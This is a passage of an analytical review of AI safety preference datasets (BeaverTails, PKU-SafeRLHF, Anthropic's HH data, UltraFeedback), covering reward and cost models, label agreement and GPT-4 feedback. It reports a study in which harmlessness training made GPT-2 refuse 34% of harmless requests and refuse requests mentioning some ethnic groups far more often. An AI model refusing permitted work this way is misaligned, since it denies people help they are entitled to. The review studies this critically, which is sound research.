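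The helpfulness and harmlessness rankings can still conflict. In the paper's other example, a user asks how to break into a government database, and both answers explain how. Labellers marked both answers as unsafe and severe, then judged answer A more helpful and answer B less harmful.

### The reward and cost models

The two rankings train two models. Each is a copy of Alpaca-7B with an extra layer that turns a question and answer into a single number. The reward model R learns from the helpfulness ranking, with the usual Bradley-Terry penalty:

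reward loss = −log sigmoid(R(more helpful) − R(less helpful))

The cost model C learns from the harmlessness ranking and the safety labels. Its loss has a part for each:

cost loss = −log sigmoid(C(more harmful) − C(less harmful)) − log sigmoid(s·C(answer)), where s = +1 for an unsafe answer and −1 for a safe one

Training averages the ranking penalty over pairs of answers and the label penalty over single answers. If the cost model gives the bribery instructions a cost of 1.2 and the lawful advice a cost of −0.8, the difference is 2.0 and the ranking penalty is 0.13. Both signs are right, so the label penalties are also small, at 0.26 for the instructions and 0.37 for the advice. If both costs were 2 higher, the difference and the ranking penalty would stay the same, but the safe answer would have a cost of 1.2 and its label penalty would rise to 1.46, so training would push that cost back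 below zero.

Ji and colleagues describe the label part of the PKU-SafeRLHF formula as an addition to the ranking loss, but the printed formula contains only the label part. This looks like a misprint.

Safe RLHF, the method for which the team built the data, uses the two models together.

### Tests of BeaverTails

Ji and colleagues trained a reward model and a cost model on 90% of the smaller BeaverTails release and tested them on the rest. The reward model matched the labellers' choice of the more helpful answer in 78.13% of pairs, and the cost model matched their choice of the more harmful answer in 74.37%. The sign of the cost matched the labellers' safety label for 95.62% of answers. Calling every answer unsafe would have matched 57%.

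The cost model is good at telling safe answers from unsafe ones but considerably worse at judging degrees of harm, and the 74% figure combines the two. When a pair contains one safe and one unsafe answer, the signs of their costs are enough to rank them, and the model almost always gets the sign right. Its accuracy on pairs with two safe or two unsafe answers must therefore be below 74%.

The team then trained Alpaca-7B with Safe RLHF and compared the result with several alternatives, using GPT-4 as the judge. The table shows how often each trained model beat the original Alpaca-7B.

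| Training | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF with separate reward and cost models | 85.57% | 82.57% |
| Same method, with the highest of 14 category probabilities as the cost | 74.00% | 64.50% |
| Same method, with the average of the 14 probabilities as the cost | 69.43% | 59.07% |
| RLHF on one combined ranking | 65.07% | 68.64% |
| RLHF on Anthropic's HH-RLHF | 64.93% | 66.21% |

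Ji and colleagues attribute the combined ranking's weaker result to the ambiguity of asking labellers to weigh two qualities at once. That's plausible, but the two versions also used different training algorithms, and only Safe RLHF had a cost model with a fixed boundary between safe and unsafe. The 20-point gap in helpfulness therefore reflects the combined effect of all these differences, not just the separate rankings.

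The comparison with the category probabilities is cleaner, since the training method stayed the same and only the source of the cost changed. Here the ranked data gained 18 points on harmlessness over the better of the two alternatives. The rankings record which answers are worse. The categories are a poor guide to this, because labellers might put a fairly mild answer in three categories and a terrible one in just one.

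It is less clear how GPT-4 reached its verdicts. With the prompt printed in the paper, GPT-4 decides whether to flag a single answer as a violation of the 14 categories, not which of two answers is more helpful. The prompt also repeats the team's own list of harms, so GPT-4 was partly checking whether the models had learned the standard used for their training data.

Even after training, the Safe RLHF model gave dangerous information in reply to a question about self-injury when its temperature was set to 1.0. Lowering the temperature to 0.001, which leaves almost no randomness, made its answers much safer.

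In a separate experiment, the team tested a moderation filter it had trained on the safety labels. Four chatbots answered 140 red-team questions, ten per category, and the filter, GPT-4 and the human labellers each judged the answers. GPT-4 agreed with the humans more closely than the filter did. The team also criticized OpenAI's moderation tool as oversensitive because, in the sexual content category, it flagged answers that the other three judges considered safe, but these were only one of GPT-3.5's ten answers and two of Vicuna-7B's. The stronger evidence against the tool is that it failed to detect any harm in several other categories.

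### PKU-SafeRLHF against BeaverTails

For the second paper, Ji and colleagues trained three Alpaca models on each dataset. Each cell below gives the win rate against the untrained model, first for helpfulness and then for harmlessness.

| Starting model | BeaverTails, separate rankings | PKU-SafeRLHF, single choice | PKU-SafeRLHF, separate rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | 76.8% / 83.7% | 81.4% / 86.1% | 87.3% / 86.5% |
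| Alpaca2-7B | 78.7% / 63.8% | 84.3% / 88.6% | 87.4% / 94.0% |
| Alpaca3-8B | 74.9% / 77.1% | 82.5% / 86.8% | 87.8% / 92.5% |

Models trained on the separate rankings in PKU-SafeRLHF beat those trained on BeaverTails in 81–90% of direct comparisons on helpfulness and 87–92% on harmlessness. The paper does not identify the judge or the source of the test questions. If the questions came from PKU-SafeRLHF, the comparison favored models trained on the newer dataset.

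Even at face value, the results don't show that the newer labels are better. All the answers in BeaverTails came from Alpaca-7B, while those in PKU-SafeRLHF came from Alpaca-7B, Alpaca2-7B and Alpaca3-8B. PKU-SafeRLHF leads on harmlessness by only 2.8 points for Alpaca-7B, whose answers are in both datasets, but by 30.2 points for Alpaca2-7B and 15.4 for Alpaca3-8B. Much of the safety gain may therefore come from using answers written by the model being trained, which would fit Meta's experience that reward models lose accuracy on unfamiliar answers.

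That explanation doesn't account for the lead in helpfulness, which is roughly 9 to 13 points for all three models. Better prompts or cleaner labels could explain that lead. The new definition of helpfulness could too, if the unnamed judge also preferred a well-explained refusal to an unexplained one.

The single-choice results, which don't use separate rankings, are better than those for BeaverTails in all six comparisons, so the change of dataset accounts for more of the improvement than dual preference does. Separate rankings add between 3 and 6 points in five of the six comparisons and almost nothing in the other. The team has still kept the design. *Safe RLHF-V* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2025) covers safety training for models that handle images and reports gains of about 34% in both safety and helpfulness from training with dual preference.

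In one test of PKU-SafeRLHF, human labellers graded the safety of answers, including some from models that had not contributed to the dataset, and the team compared the grades with the cost model's scores. A cost of zero fell between the highest unsafe grade and the lowest safe grade, where the training loss was designed to put it.

The team also trained a moderation filter, which correctly classified 93% of question-answer pairs as safe or unsafe. Meta's Llama Guard 2 classified 88% correctly, and the tools from OpenAI and Google 53% each. The test used the Peking University categories, which put those tools at a disadvantage because they use their own definitions of harm. The team's filter was less accurate at rating severity. It correctly identified 85% of moderate cases, but only 64% of severe ones and 47% of minor ones.

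## Errors and disagreement in the Peking University labels

The people who labelled BeaverTails agreed fairly well about whether an answer was safe, but often disagreed about which of two answers was better. According to Ji and colleagues, the labellers gave the same safety label 81.68% of the time. They agreed on which answer was more helpful 62.39% of the time and which was less harmful 60.91% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if they had chosen at random.

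### What the agreement rates imply

Suppose that every labeller is right with the same probability p, and that one labeller's mistakes have nothing to do with another's. Two labellers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement = p² + (1 − p)², which gives p = (1 + √(2 × agreement − 1)) / 2

For the safety labels, 2 × 0.8168 − 1 is 0.6336. Its square root is 0.796, so p is about 0.90.

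Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for agreement by luck. It is 0 when labellers agree no more often than chance would produce and 1 when they always agree:

kappa = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Since 55.36% of the safety labels are "unsafe", two labellers who labelled at random in that proportion would agree 0.5536² + 0.4464² = 50.6% of the time. For the rankings, chance agreement is 50%, provided that the order of the answers is unrelated to which one is preferred.

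| Judgement | Agreement | Accuracy of one labeller | Kappa | Accuracy of a majority of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe or unsafe | 81.68% | 90% | 0.63 | 97% |
| Which answer is more helpful | 62.39% | 75% | 0.25 | 84% |
| Which answer is less harmful | 60.91% | 73% | 0.22 | 82% |

If these figures are accurate, about 34,000 of the 333,963 safety labels are wrong, as are about 91,000 of the helpfulness choices and 96,000 of the harmlessness choices. A developer can remove many of these errors by combining several people's labels, as the last column shows. This should also work for rankings, since several people evidently ranked the same answers in the full version of BeaverTails. That version has 3.6 comparisons per distinct answer, against 1.0 in the smaller version, which has one labeller per answer.

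The calculation assumes that one answer really is better. The labelling guide described complete ties as very rare and told labellers to add a note or mark them as "very uncertain". If two answers were just hard to tell apart, labellers had to use their best judgement. When labellers have to choose between two answers that are almost equally good, they can disagree without either choice being wrong.

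The calculation also assumes that all items are equally hard. If 63% of the answers were obvious and labellers guessed on the rest, they would still agree on 82% of safety labels, but their average accuracy would be 82%, not 90%. Their mistakes may not be independent, because they learned from the same guide, and shared errors raise agreement without improving accuracy. Ji and colleagues also give no formula for their agreement rates. If the rates count only items on which three labellers all agreed, the implied accuracies rise to 93%, 85% and 85%.

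The BeaverTails paper reports a result that doesn't fit the table: the cost model trained on the smaller version matched 95.62% of the safety labels in its test data. If labellers there had disagreed as often as in the full version, no model could have matched more than about 90%, because a model cannot predict a labeller's random errors. Either the smaller version has more consistent labels, or some answers appeared in both the training and the test data. Each answer belongs to several pairs, and the paper does not explain whether the team put all the pairs for a question in the same set.

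Labellers also agreed on harmlessness less often than the labelling rules would suggest. They had to rank every safe answer above every unsafe one, so they should have agreed on any pair with one of each. Even if they had ranked all the other pairs at random, only 22% of pairs could have been mixed for overall agreement to be as low as 60.91%. That seems too few for a dataset in which 45% of the labels are "safe". More likely, labellers sometimes saw the same two answers with different safety labels, and the rule then forced them to rank the answers in opposite orders.

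### An outside estimate of label errors

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility*, used an algorithm instead of a second team of labellers to look for wrong labels in safety datasets. The algorithm represents the meaning of each entry as a list of numbers and finds the two most similar entries. It assumes that all three have the same correct label, and uses the differences between their recorded labels to estimate how often labellers err in each direction. It then changes labels that clash with those of similar entries.

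| Dataset | Labels the algorithm changed | Estimated share of safe entries with an "unsafe" label | Estimated share of unsafe entries with a "safe" label |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 6.96% | 15.4% | 11.1% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, 2023 beta | 4.46% | 12.5% | 10.7% |
| Anthropic's red-team data | 12.36% | 17.4% | 18.7% |
| Anthropic's harmlessness data | 15.11% | 49.8% | 50.2% |

In one BeaverTails entry, a user asks how to hack Amazon to get free books, and the model replies that there is no legal way to do it. A labeller had marked the entry unsafe, and the algorithm changed the label to safe. In the beta version of PKU-SafeRLHF, the algorithm changed the label on a list of insults for French people from safe to unsafe. The estimates for the beta don't apply to version 1.0.

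The two error rates for BeaverTails together imply that about 13% of its safety labels are wrong. This is close to the 10% that the agreement rates suggest, but the two estimates probably aren't independent. Zhu and colleagues used more than 300,000 BeaverTails entries, so they seem to have kept the repeated copies of each answer. If so, the entries most similar to a given entry would often be the same answer labelled by other people, and the algorithm would largely be measuring disagreement between labellers.

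The team compared the algorithm with human judgement only on Civil Comments, a collection of about two million online comments. Annotators reviewed 1,000 comments that the algorithm had flagged for a label change and agreed with 415 of the changes, so on this evidence its individual corrections are unreliable. They also found 189 errors among 1,000 comments it had not flagged. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the algorithm detects 69% of errors, but flagged comments made up half of this sample and only about 5% of the whole collection. Adjusted for that difference, the same results imply that it detects roughly a tenth of all errors.

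Correcting the BeaverTails labels also made little practical difference. Zhu and colleagues trained two small language models, BERT and GPT-2, to classify answers as safe or unsafe, and tested them on entries where the original and corrected labels agreed. The corrections raised BERT's accuracy from 91.64% to 92.05% and GPT-2's from 90.30% to 91.31%. A classifier can average out scattered mistakes when most labels are right. The rankings are more worrying because their error rate is probably more than twice as high, and Zhu and colleagues did not examine them.

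The figures for Anthropic's data overstate its faults. Zhu and colleagues split each harmlessness comparison into its two replies and labeled the preferred one safe and the other unsafe, although both may be harmful. In the red-team data, they gave every part of a conversation the label of the whole conversation. Still, error rates near 50% show that being preferred in a comparison is almost no guide to whether a reply is safe.

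### Problems shared with Anthropic's data

Researchers at McGill University and the Mila institute in Canada looked more closely at those winning replies. Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, read about 4,200 conversations that Anthropic's crowdworkers had preferred as less harmful, a tenth of the total, and sorted them into three groups:

| Preferred conversation | Share |
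|---|---|
| Acceptable: the model refuses or explains the problem | 11.8% |
| Unhelpful: the model produces nonsense, repeats the question or fails to understand it | 44.5% |
| Harmful: the alternative was even worse | 43.7% |

When the researchers labelled 400 conversations again, their kappa was only 0.50, so these shares are approximate. The overall proportions hardly changed, however.

They then trained GPT-2 and two other older models on the data. The version of GPT-2 trained only on Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons refused almost no requests. Training on the harmlessness comparisons raised its refusals of dangerous requests to 61%, but also raised its refusals of harmless requests to 34%. The word "sorry" appeared in 20% of its answers, and the model became more likely to reply that it did not understand. Software counted stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" as refusals, so some of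 the apparent gain in safety came from confused replies.

BeaverTails has both of these problems in some form. Since 55% of its safety labels are "unsafe", about 31% of pairs would contain two unsafe answers even if answers to the same question were no more alike than answers to different questions. The real share is probably higher. The preferred answer in these pairs is also harmful. But the safety labels, which Anthropic's comparisons lack, let a developer find and exclude these pairs, and they train the cost model to score both answers as unsafe.

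A meaningless answer can also count as safe in BeaverTails, because it poses no risk. Chehbouni and colleagues trained a classifier on their own labels and applied it to the BeaverTails answers marked safe. It classified 19% of them as unhelpful, compared with 44.5% in Anthropic's data. The 19% is a rough estimate, because the classifier was trained on a different dataset and identified only 79% of unhelpful conversations in its own test. The same passage of their paper describes BeaverTails as 55% harmless and 45% harmful, which appears to reverse the figures in the original BeaverTails paper.

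Dual preference partly solves the problem of empty answers, because Safe RLHF uses both the helpfulness and harmlessness rankings. A nonsensical answer may rank higher for harmlessness, but it should rank lower for helpfulness. A developer who trains on the harmlessness ranking alone would reward the same evasive answers that Anthropic's data rewards.

In the audit, GPT-2 trained on the full Anthropic data refused 92% of harmless requests that mentioned African Americans but only 20% of those that mentioned older people. Some ethnic and religious groups appear far more often in the hostile questions than in ordinary ones, so a model can learn to treat a group's name as a sign that a request is harmful. BeaverTails may cause the same problem, because it takes many of its questions from Anthropic's red-team data and has few ordinary questions to balance them. A developer who uses it should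 probably mix in general data and test for this effect.

The Peking University datasets define harm better than Anthropic's does. Anthropic deliberately let its crowdworkers decide what counted as harmful, and some of their attempts to provoke the model were as mild as asking what it would write in alphabet soup. Chehbouni and colleagues criticized the lack of severity labels, because training then gives a silly question as much weight as a violent one. PKU-SafeRLHF has severity labels, although its guide does not always use them consistently.

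### Weak questions and answers

PKU-SafeRLHF reduced the garbled text in BeaverTails by 32%. The rest may remain because the filter for garbled text examined only the candidates for the second answer in each pair. The first answer may also have been generated at a high temperature. According to the paper's main text, it came from the model's default settings, but an appendix lists a temperature of 1.5 for both answers.

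Labellers could also remove faulty items from PKU-SafeRLHF. Their guide lists one-word prompts, questions that lack necessary context, nearly identical answers, and subjects beyond the labeller's knowledge, such as physics or programming. This is useful because forced choices on such items add mostly noise.

The models that wrote the answers were still weak. One reason Ji and colleagues give for using them is transparency. They had trained the Alpacas on public data, so other researchers could trace how later training changed them. But the BeaverTails paper had promised a million rankings of answers from a diverse range of public models. The second dataset has 166,800 preference records, and all the answers come from three small models of the same family. Such answers contain plenty of obvious failures but probably few of the subtler ones that a stronger model would produce.

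Because BeaverTails repeats answers, a model tested on a random split of it can score well by remembering answers from training. If each answer appears three times and 90% of the rows go into training, 99% of the test rows will have a copy in the training data. To avoid this contamination, a developer has to keep all the rows for a question in the same split.

PKU-SafeRLHF has many more prompts, but language models wrote most of them at a temperature of 0.2 or 0.3, which favors predictable wording. Although the team asked for a range from minor to severe harm, 72.5% of the unsafe answers were labelled "moderate", the middle level. The models may not have followed the instructions, or labellers may have used "moderate" as the default.

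### Overlapping and rare categories

The BeaverTails guide lists money laundering under both financial crime and organized crime. The labels for discrimination and hate speech often occur together, with a correlation of 0.41, where 1 means they always coincide. "Violence" also tends to occur with "non-violent unethical behavior". Ji and colleagues explain that the violence category includes incitement and detailed instructions for crimes, which need not involve physical force.

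The categories in PKU-SafeRLHF's longer list still overlap. Economic crime and white-collar crime have a correlation of 0.55, higher than the correlation between discrimination and hate speech in BeaverTails. The team says that these categories overlap in the real world and that most others are distinct, but it acknowledges that annotators disagreed over categories and that finer distinctions made overlap harder to avoid. The difficulty shows in the team's own moderation filter, which found exactly the right set of categories in only 71.3% of cases.

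Some of the confusion comes from the guide. In one example, a user asks how to punish a schoolmate with force, and the model suggests beating him with an iron rod in an alley. The guide grades this as minor harm because the injuries are unlikely to be life-threatening, even though it defines minor harm as something that breaks no law and needs no outside help. Another example uses a category, "negative pessimism", and a severity level, "major harm", that are not on the official lists. Contradictions like these may help explain why the filter recognized fewer than half of the minor cases.

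BeaverTails has few examples of child abuse or animal abuse, and the team promised to add more. PKU-SafeRLHF no longer has a separate category for child abuse, and its paper again promises more data for rare categories. A good overall score on either dataset is therefore weak evidence of good performance on these harms.

### Whose values the labels record

Ji and colleagues acknowledge that the BeaverTails labellers had similar cultural backgrounds, which could narrow the range of preferences in the data even though the labellers tried to apply universal values. The team planned to recruit more widely through the international online work marketplaces Amazon Mechanical Turk and Upwork. For PKU-SafeRLHF, it instead employed 28 full-time annotators, whose pay it compares with Beijing's minimum wage. The PKU-SafeRLHF paper mentions neither the recruitment plan nor the labellers' backgrounds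 among its limitations.

Greater diversity would probably have lowered the agreement rates. The team rejected batches that departed from its standard, so the written guides matter at least as much as the people who followed them.

Much of the BeaverTails guide concerns American controversies. It classes the claim that most Trump supporters have little education as unsafe. It also tells labellers to expect caution about racial statistics, such as unemployment rates, even when the figures are correct. It treats strong opinions about the US president, the Chinese government, celebrities or eating dog meat as unsafe. Many Western companies also want their chatbots to avoid taking sides, so this preference for neutrality is not distinctively Chinese.

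The treatment of protest is harder to separate from Chinese politics. The BeaverTails guide classes encouraging users to join demonstrations as unsafe, with no exception for peaceful or lawful ones. PKU-SafeRLHF goes into more detail:

| Severity | Endangering national security | Disrupting public order |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Privately discussing "reactionary" topics | Small disturbances in public places |
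| Moderate | Undermining the government's credibility; calling for its overthrow without acting | Organizing unauthorized medium-sized protests |
| Severe | Inciting and organizing regional independence | Large riots; widespread protests that turn violent |

The scale rates both an unauthorized but peaceful march and an act of violence that kills one person as moderate in severity. It also does not distinguish between lawful and forcible campaigns for independence. One of the team's sample harmful questions is how to promote a political movement for a region's complete independence, and the version with added context is about Texas.

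In a worked example, a user who is disappointed with society asks how to protest against the government. One answer sets out a plan for armed revolt. The other recommends mass demonstrations, but also fake accounts and misleading posts. The guide calls the second answer safer but still unsafe, with moderate harm, partly because it may slightly weaken the government's credibility. Many people elsewhere would object to the answer's deception, but not to its effect on the government's credibility.

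A developer who rejects these standards can fairly easily remove or relabel the answers in PKU-SafeRLHF's two political categories. This is harder in BeaverTails, which puts advice to join a demonstration in the same category as instructions for violent crime, so someone would have to read the answers to separate them.

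## How Tsinghua University collected labels from GPT-4

The Tsinghua group used GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, instead of hired labellers to score all 255,864 answers in UltraFeedback against written standards. Researchers call such labels AI feedback.

### Where AI feedback came from

Anthropic set out the method in *Constitutional AI* (2022), which aimed to train a harmless chatbot without human labels for harmful text. A model criticized and revised its own answers to follow a list of written principles. It then produced pairs of answers, a language model picked the better one in each pair, and a reward model learned from these choices. People still supplied the labels for helpfulness. Crowdworkers judged the resulting chatbot at least as harmless as one trained on human harmlessness labels. The labelling model recognized harm better when it reasoned step by step.

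Google's *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) then compared reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People preferred the models trained by each method about equally often across three writing tasks. AI feedback worked even when the labelling model was no larger than the model being trained.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the statistics behind these methods, describes AI feedback as a substitution. The probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B gives way to the probability that a model does:

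P_human(A preferred to B) → P_AI(A preferred to B)

The rest of the training stays the same, so the reward model learns the AI judge's biases along with its sound judgments. If the judge rates long answers higher, training will produce longer answers.

Open datasets of GPT-4 ratings already existed when the Tsinghua group began work on UltraFeedback. The August 2023 survey *Examining User-Friendly and Open-Sourced Large GPT Models* lists one in which GPT-4 rated answers from itself, GPT-3.5 and Meta's OPT-IML. UltraFeedback was larger, collected answers from a wider range of models and used a more detailed marking scheme.

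The approach suited a university group with no labelling workforce. UltraFeedback contains about a million scores, four for each answer. At one minute per score, people would have needed about 17,000 hours, not counting the training and rejected batches that slowed the work on BeaverTails. GPT-4 needed only instructions and a program to send requests, although OpenAI charged for each request. Cui and colleagues explain that time and budget still limited them to single-turn conversations.

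### Prompts from six collections

The team wanted a model's answers to have four qualities, so it looked for prompts that would test them:

| Source | What it contains | Prompts taken |
|---|---|---|
| ShareGPT | Conversations that users had with ChatGPT and shared online | 20,000 |
| UltraChat | Conversations that Tsinghua researchers generated with ChatGPT | 10,000 |
| Evol-Instruct | Instructions that a language model rewrote to make them harder | 10,000 |
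| FLAN | Academic language tasks in the form of instructions | 3,000 that call for step-by-step reasoning, and 10 from each of many other tasks |
| TruthfulQA | Questions that invite popular misconceptions | All |
| FalseQA | Questions with a false premise | All |

FalseQA, for example, tests whether a model notices that a question assumes something false. The three collections whose prompt counts in the table are not round numbers supplied about 24,000 prompts in total.

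To limit contamination, the team searched for prompts that shared 13 consecutive words with any of three test sets it planned to use, and removed the 48 it found. It did not check other tests thoroughly and advised developers to do so themselves. Such checks matter because UltraFeedback includes every question from TruthfulQA, a popular test.

### Seventeen models and more than forty principles

For each prompt, the team drew four models at random from a pool of 17 and collected an answer from each. The pool contained GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Google's Bard; ten models based on Meta's LLaMA and Llama 2; and four others, including Falcon-40B and Pythia-12B. Answers from a single model would often have been about equally good, so small differences in their scores would have been mostly noise. Peking University had instead raised one model's temperature to get varied answers.

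Each answering model also received a "principle", an extra instruction about how to behave. The honesty principle was to use phrases such as "I guess" when unsure and to admit not knowing. The "verbalized calibration" principle was to end the answer with a confidence percentage. The researchers wrote one principle each for honesty, calibration, truthfulness and helpfulness, and GPT-4 wrote ten variations on each. The researchers decided which kinds of principle suited each source of prompts, and a program picked a principle of those kinds at random for each answer. Differences between two answers to the same prompt can therefore come from the instructions as well as from the quality of the models.

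### Four scores for every answer

GPT-4 gave each answer a score from 1 to 5 on four aspects:

- **Instruction-following:** the answer does what the user asked and respects any restrictions, such as a word limit.
- **Truthfulness:** it invents no facts and contradicts neither the prompt nor itself.
- **Honesty:** it expresses uncertainty where the model is unsure.
- **Helpfulness:** it gives useful and correct information.

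A model's answer can be honest without being truthful, as when it gives the wrong year for a battle but adds "I'm not certain."

The team split the judgement for the same reason that Peking University used dual preference: a single score would force the judge to weigh different qualities against each other. For each aspect, GPT-4 also received a document that defined the quality and described what every score meant, so that it would not make up its own standard. These are the levels for instruction-following:

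| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 | The answer is irrelevant |
| 2 | It addresses one part of the request, and poorly |
| 3 | It meets either the goal or the restrictions and neglects the other, or deviates slightly from both |
| 4 | It is nearly right, with minor deviations |
| 5 | It meets every requirement |

GPT-4 scored all four answers to a prompt in one request. If it had scored them separately, it might have been stricter with some than with others, and the difference would have looked like a difference in quality. But a model that scores several answers together can favor one because of its position. Cui and colleagues found a severe case in SteamSHP, an older reward model that compares two answers at a time. On Anthropic's data, it identified the better answer 72.0% of the time when that answer came first and only 38.8% of the time when it came second. GPT-4's scores may have a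 milder form of this bias.

Finally, GPT-4 had to give a rationale for every score, to tie the number to the written standard. In one example, it gave a 5 to a model's answer about the best time to take vitamin D, explaining that the answer covered both the general consensus and individual circumstances. However, GPT-4 wrote each rating before its rationale. Because a language model generates text in order, the rationale could not improve that rating, so the rationales are probably more useful for checking the labels than they were for producing them.

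### A separate critique

GPT-4 also critiqued each answer in a separate request, acting as a teacher. It described the answer's weaknesses and suggested improvements without revealing a correct answer, then gave an overall score from 1 to 10. UltraFeedback therefore measures general quality with both the average of the four aspect scores and the overall score from the critique.

Each prompt took eight requests to GPT-4, four for the aspect ratings and four for the critiques, which made roughly 512,000 requests in total. Argilla, a company that makes data-labelling tools, later built Cui and colleagues' rating instructions into its software. It added an option to ask for a single rating covering all four aspects, to reduce the number of requests.

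### From scores to preference pairs

Suppose a user asks, "Which vegetables can I sow in October? Answer in under 50 words." Four models reply, and GPT-4 gives these invented scores:

| Answer | Instruction-following | Truthfulness | Honesty | Helpfulness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: broad beans and garlic, with a short tip on each | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4.75 |
| B: the same vegetables, in 200 words | 3 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4.00 |
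| C: "Broad beans, probably." | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4.00 |
| D: a recipe for tomato soup | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2.00 |

Four answers can form six pairs. A has a higher average score than B, C and D, and B and C each have a higher average than D. B and C have the same average, so they don't form a preference pair, even though they have different faults (B is too long and C lacks detail). The prompt therefore yields five preference pairs, close to the 5.3 per prompt in the real dataset.

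The size of the gap also matters in training. Cui and colleagues subtracted a margin m from the difference between the two rewards, as Meta had done for Llama 2:

penalty = −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m)

The margin, m, is the gap between GPT-4's scores, scaled to be no more than 1. If the gap is divided by 4, its largest possible value, then m is about 0.69 for A against D and 0.19 for A against B. Suppose the reward model scores A exactly 1.0 higher than each of the others. Both pairs would have a penalty of 0.31 without a margin, but the margin raises it to 0.55 for A against D and 0.37 for A against B, so training pushes harder to separate the good answer from the irrelevant one.

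Many developers instead use a binarized version of UltraFeedback, with one pair per prompt. According to *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization-based LM Alignment?* (2025), the chosen answer is the one with the highest overall score, and the rejected answer is picked at random from the other three. In the example, A would be chosen, and B, C or D could be rejected. A random pick often gives an easy comparison, such as A against D, and the developer loses the information in the remaining pairs.

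### How well the reward model predicts human choices

The team trained a reward model, UltraRM, from the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. They tested whether it could predict the preferred answer in four datasets of human choices. They trained one version on UltraFeedback alone and the others on UltraFeedback plus about 410,000 pairs from Stanford Human Preferences (SHP), OpenAI's summarization data and Anthropic Helpful.

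| Training data | Anthropic Helpful | OpenAI WebGPT | OpenAI summarization | SHP | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback alone, average of the four aspects | 66.7% | 65.1% | 66.8% | 68.4% | 66.8% |
| UltraFeedback (overall score) and human data | 71.0% | 62.0% | 73.0% | 73.6% | 69.9% |
| UltraFeedback (average of the four aspects) and human data | 71.0% | 65.2% | 74.0% | 73.7% | 71.0% |

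The 71.0% average slightly overstates UltraFeedback's quality, because the model had also trained on data from three of the four test sources. On WebGPT, which none of the versions had trained on, the extra human data raised accuracy by only 0.1 points. The 66.8% for UltraFeedback alone is the better measure of the quality of GPT-4's labels. It is well above the 50% expected from guessing, and UltraFeedback's preference data contains no human labels.

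Cui and colleagues first reported that UltraRM led other open reward models by 8.1 points on WebGPT. They listed SteamSHP at 51.6% in that comparison but at 62.6% in a later breakdown of its results. Against the higher score, the version of UltraRM trained only on UltraFeedback leads by only 2.5 points. Meta's unreleased reward model, about five times as large, was more accurate than UltraRM on all three tests for which the team could compare them.

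Averaging the four aspect scores worked better than using the overall score, mainly on WebGPT. Cui and colleagues offer two explanations. Separate aspects may give a more precise assessment, and GPT-4 scored the four answers together for the aspects but one at a time for the critiques. The experiment can't separate these effects.

*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found similar results in an independent test, which used DPO to train the same 13-billion-parameter chat model separately on each of 14 preference datasets. Before this training, the model averaged 56.8 across tests of knowledge, reasoning, coding, truthfulness, safety and instruction-following. UltraFeedback raised the average to 61.0 with the averaged aspects and 60.3 with the overall score, both higher than with any other dataset. The 0.7-point gap is small. The paper also tested subsets of UltraFeedback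 and concluded that scoring separate aspects mattered more than having strong models write the answers, which is encouraging for groups that can't afford many answers from the best models.

### Whether GPT-4 agrees with people

The first version of the UltraFeedback paper reports that people agreed with GPT-4 on 74.2% of 100 random pairs. Cui and colleagues considered this good because qualified human annotators agree with one another about 70% of the time. With so few pairs, the true rate could easily be anywhere between 66% and 83%. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), a study of preference datasets, cites lower agreement of 59–68% from the paper's later figures.

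Even the lower range is similar to the 62% agreement between BeaverTails labellers on helpfulness, although the tasks differ. However, GPT-4's mistakes are harder to remove. When several people label a pair, some of their errors cancel out. Asking GPT-4 several times would make its scores less random, but it would not remove a consistent preference for a certain style.

*When Data is the Algorithm* also treats UltraRM's accuracy of 66–71% as a sign of noise in UltraFeedback. This evidence is weaker because the human labels in the tests also contain errors, so even a reward model that had learned GPT-4's preferences perfectly would fail to match some of them.

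### Better answers from UltraLM

The team next used UltraRM to improve its own chat model, UltraLM-13B. The simplest method, best-of-n sampling, doesn't train the chat model further. The model writes n answers, and the user receives the one UltraRM scores highest. The team tested this method with AlpacaEval, in which GPT-4 compares answers with those of an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003.

| Answers sampled | Win rate |
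|---|---|
| 1 | 76.53% |
| 2 | 84.64% |
| 16 | 91.54% |

One prompt was a question about what the @ symbol does in Python. A single sample gave a confused answer and received a reward of −0.73. The better of two samples was much longer and scored −0.10, but it wrongly tied the symbol to one use. The best of 16 samples scored 0.42 and correctly explained that @ applies a "decorator", which changes how a function behaves. UltraRM ranked these answers sensibly, although it gave the long wrong answer a higher score than the short wrong one.

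Best-of-16 sampling costs 16 times as much computation for every reply, so the team also trained UltraLM with PPO. Training ran for 80 rounds of 512 answers each, and GPT-4 judged the results:

| Test | Opponent | Win rate before PPO | Win rate after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | text-davinci-003 | 80.7% | 86.3% |
| Evol-Instruct | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 40.4% | 57.8% |
| UltraChat | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 38.2% | 64.9% |
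| Average | | 53.1% | 69.7% |

The trained model had the highest average score of the open models compared, including a Llama 2 chat model with 70 billion parameters. The average gain of 16.6 points overstates the method's benefit, because the two largest gains came on Evol-Instruct and UltraChat, which also supplied nearly a third of UltraFeedback's prompts. The gain on AlpacaEval was 5.6 points. The team had removed the prompts that overlapped with the tests, but the remaining ones were still similar to the test prompts.

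GPT-4 judged these tests and had also supplied the labels, so the results partly measure how well UltraLM learned to give answers that GPT-4 prefers. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Liu and Cohan, 2024) uses a later version of AlpacaEval that, unlike the original, corrects for GPT-4's bias towards long answers.

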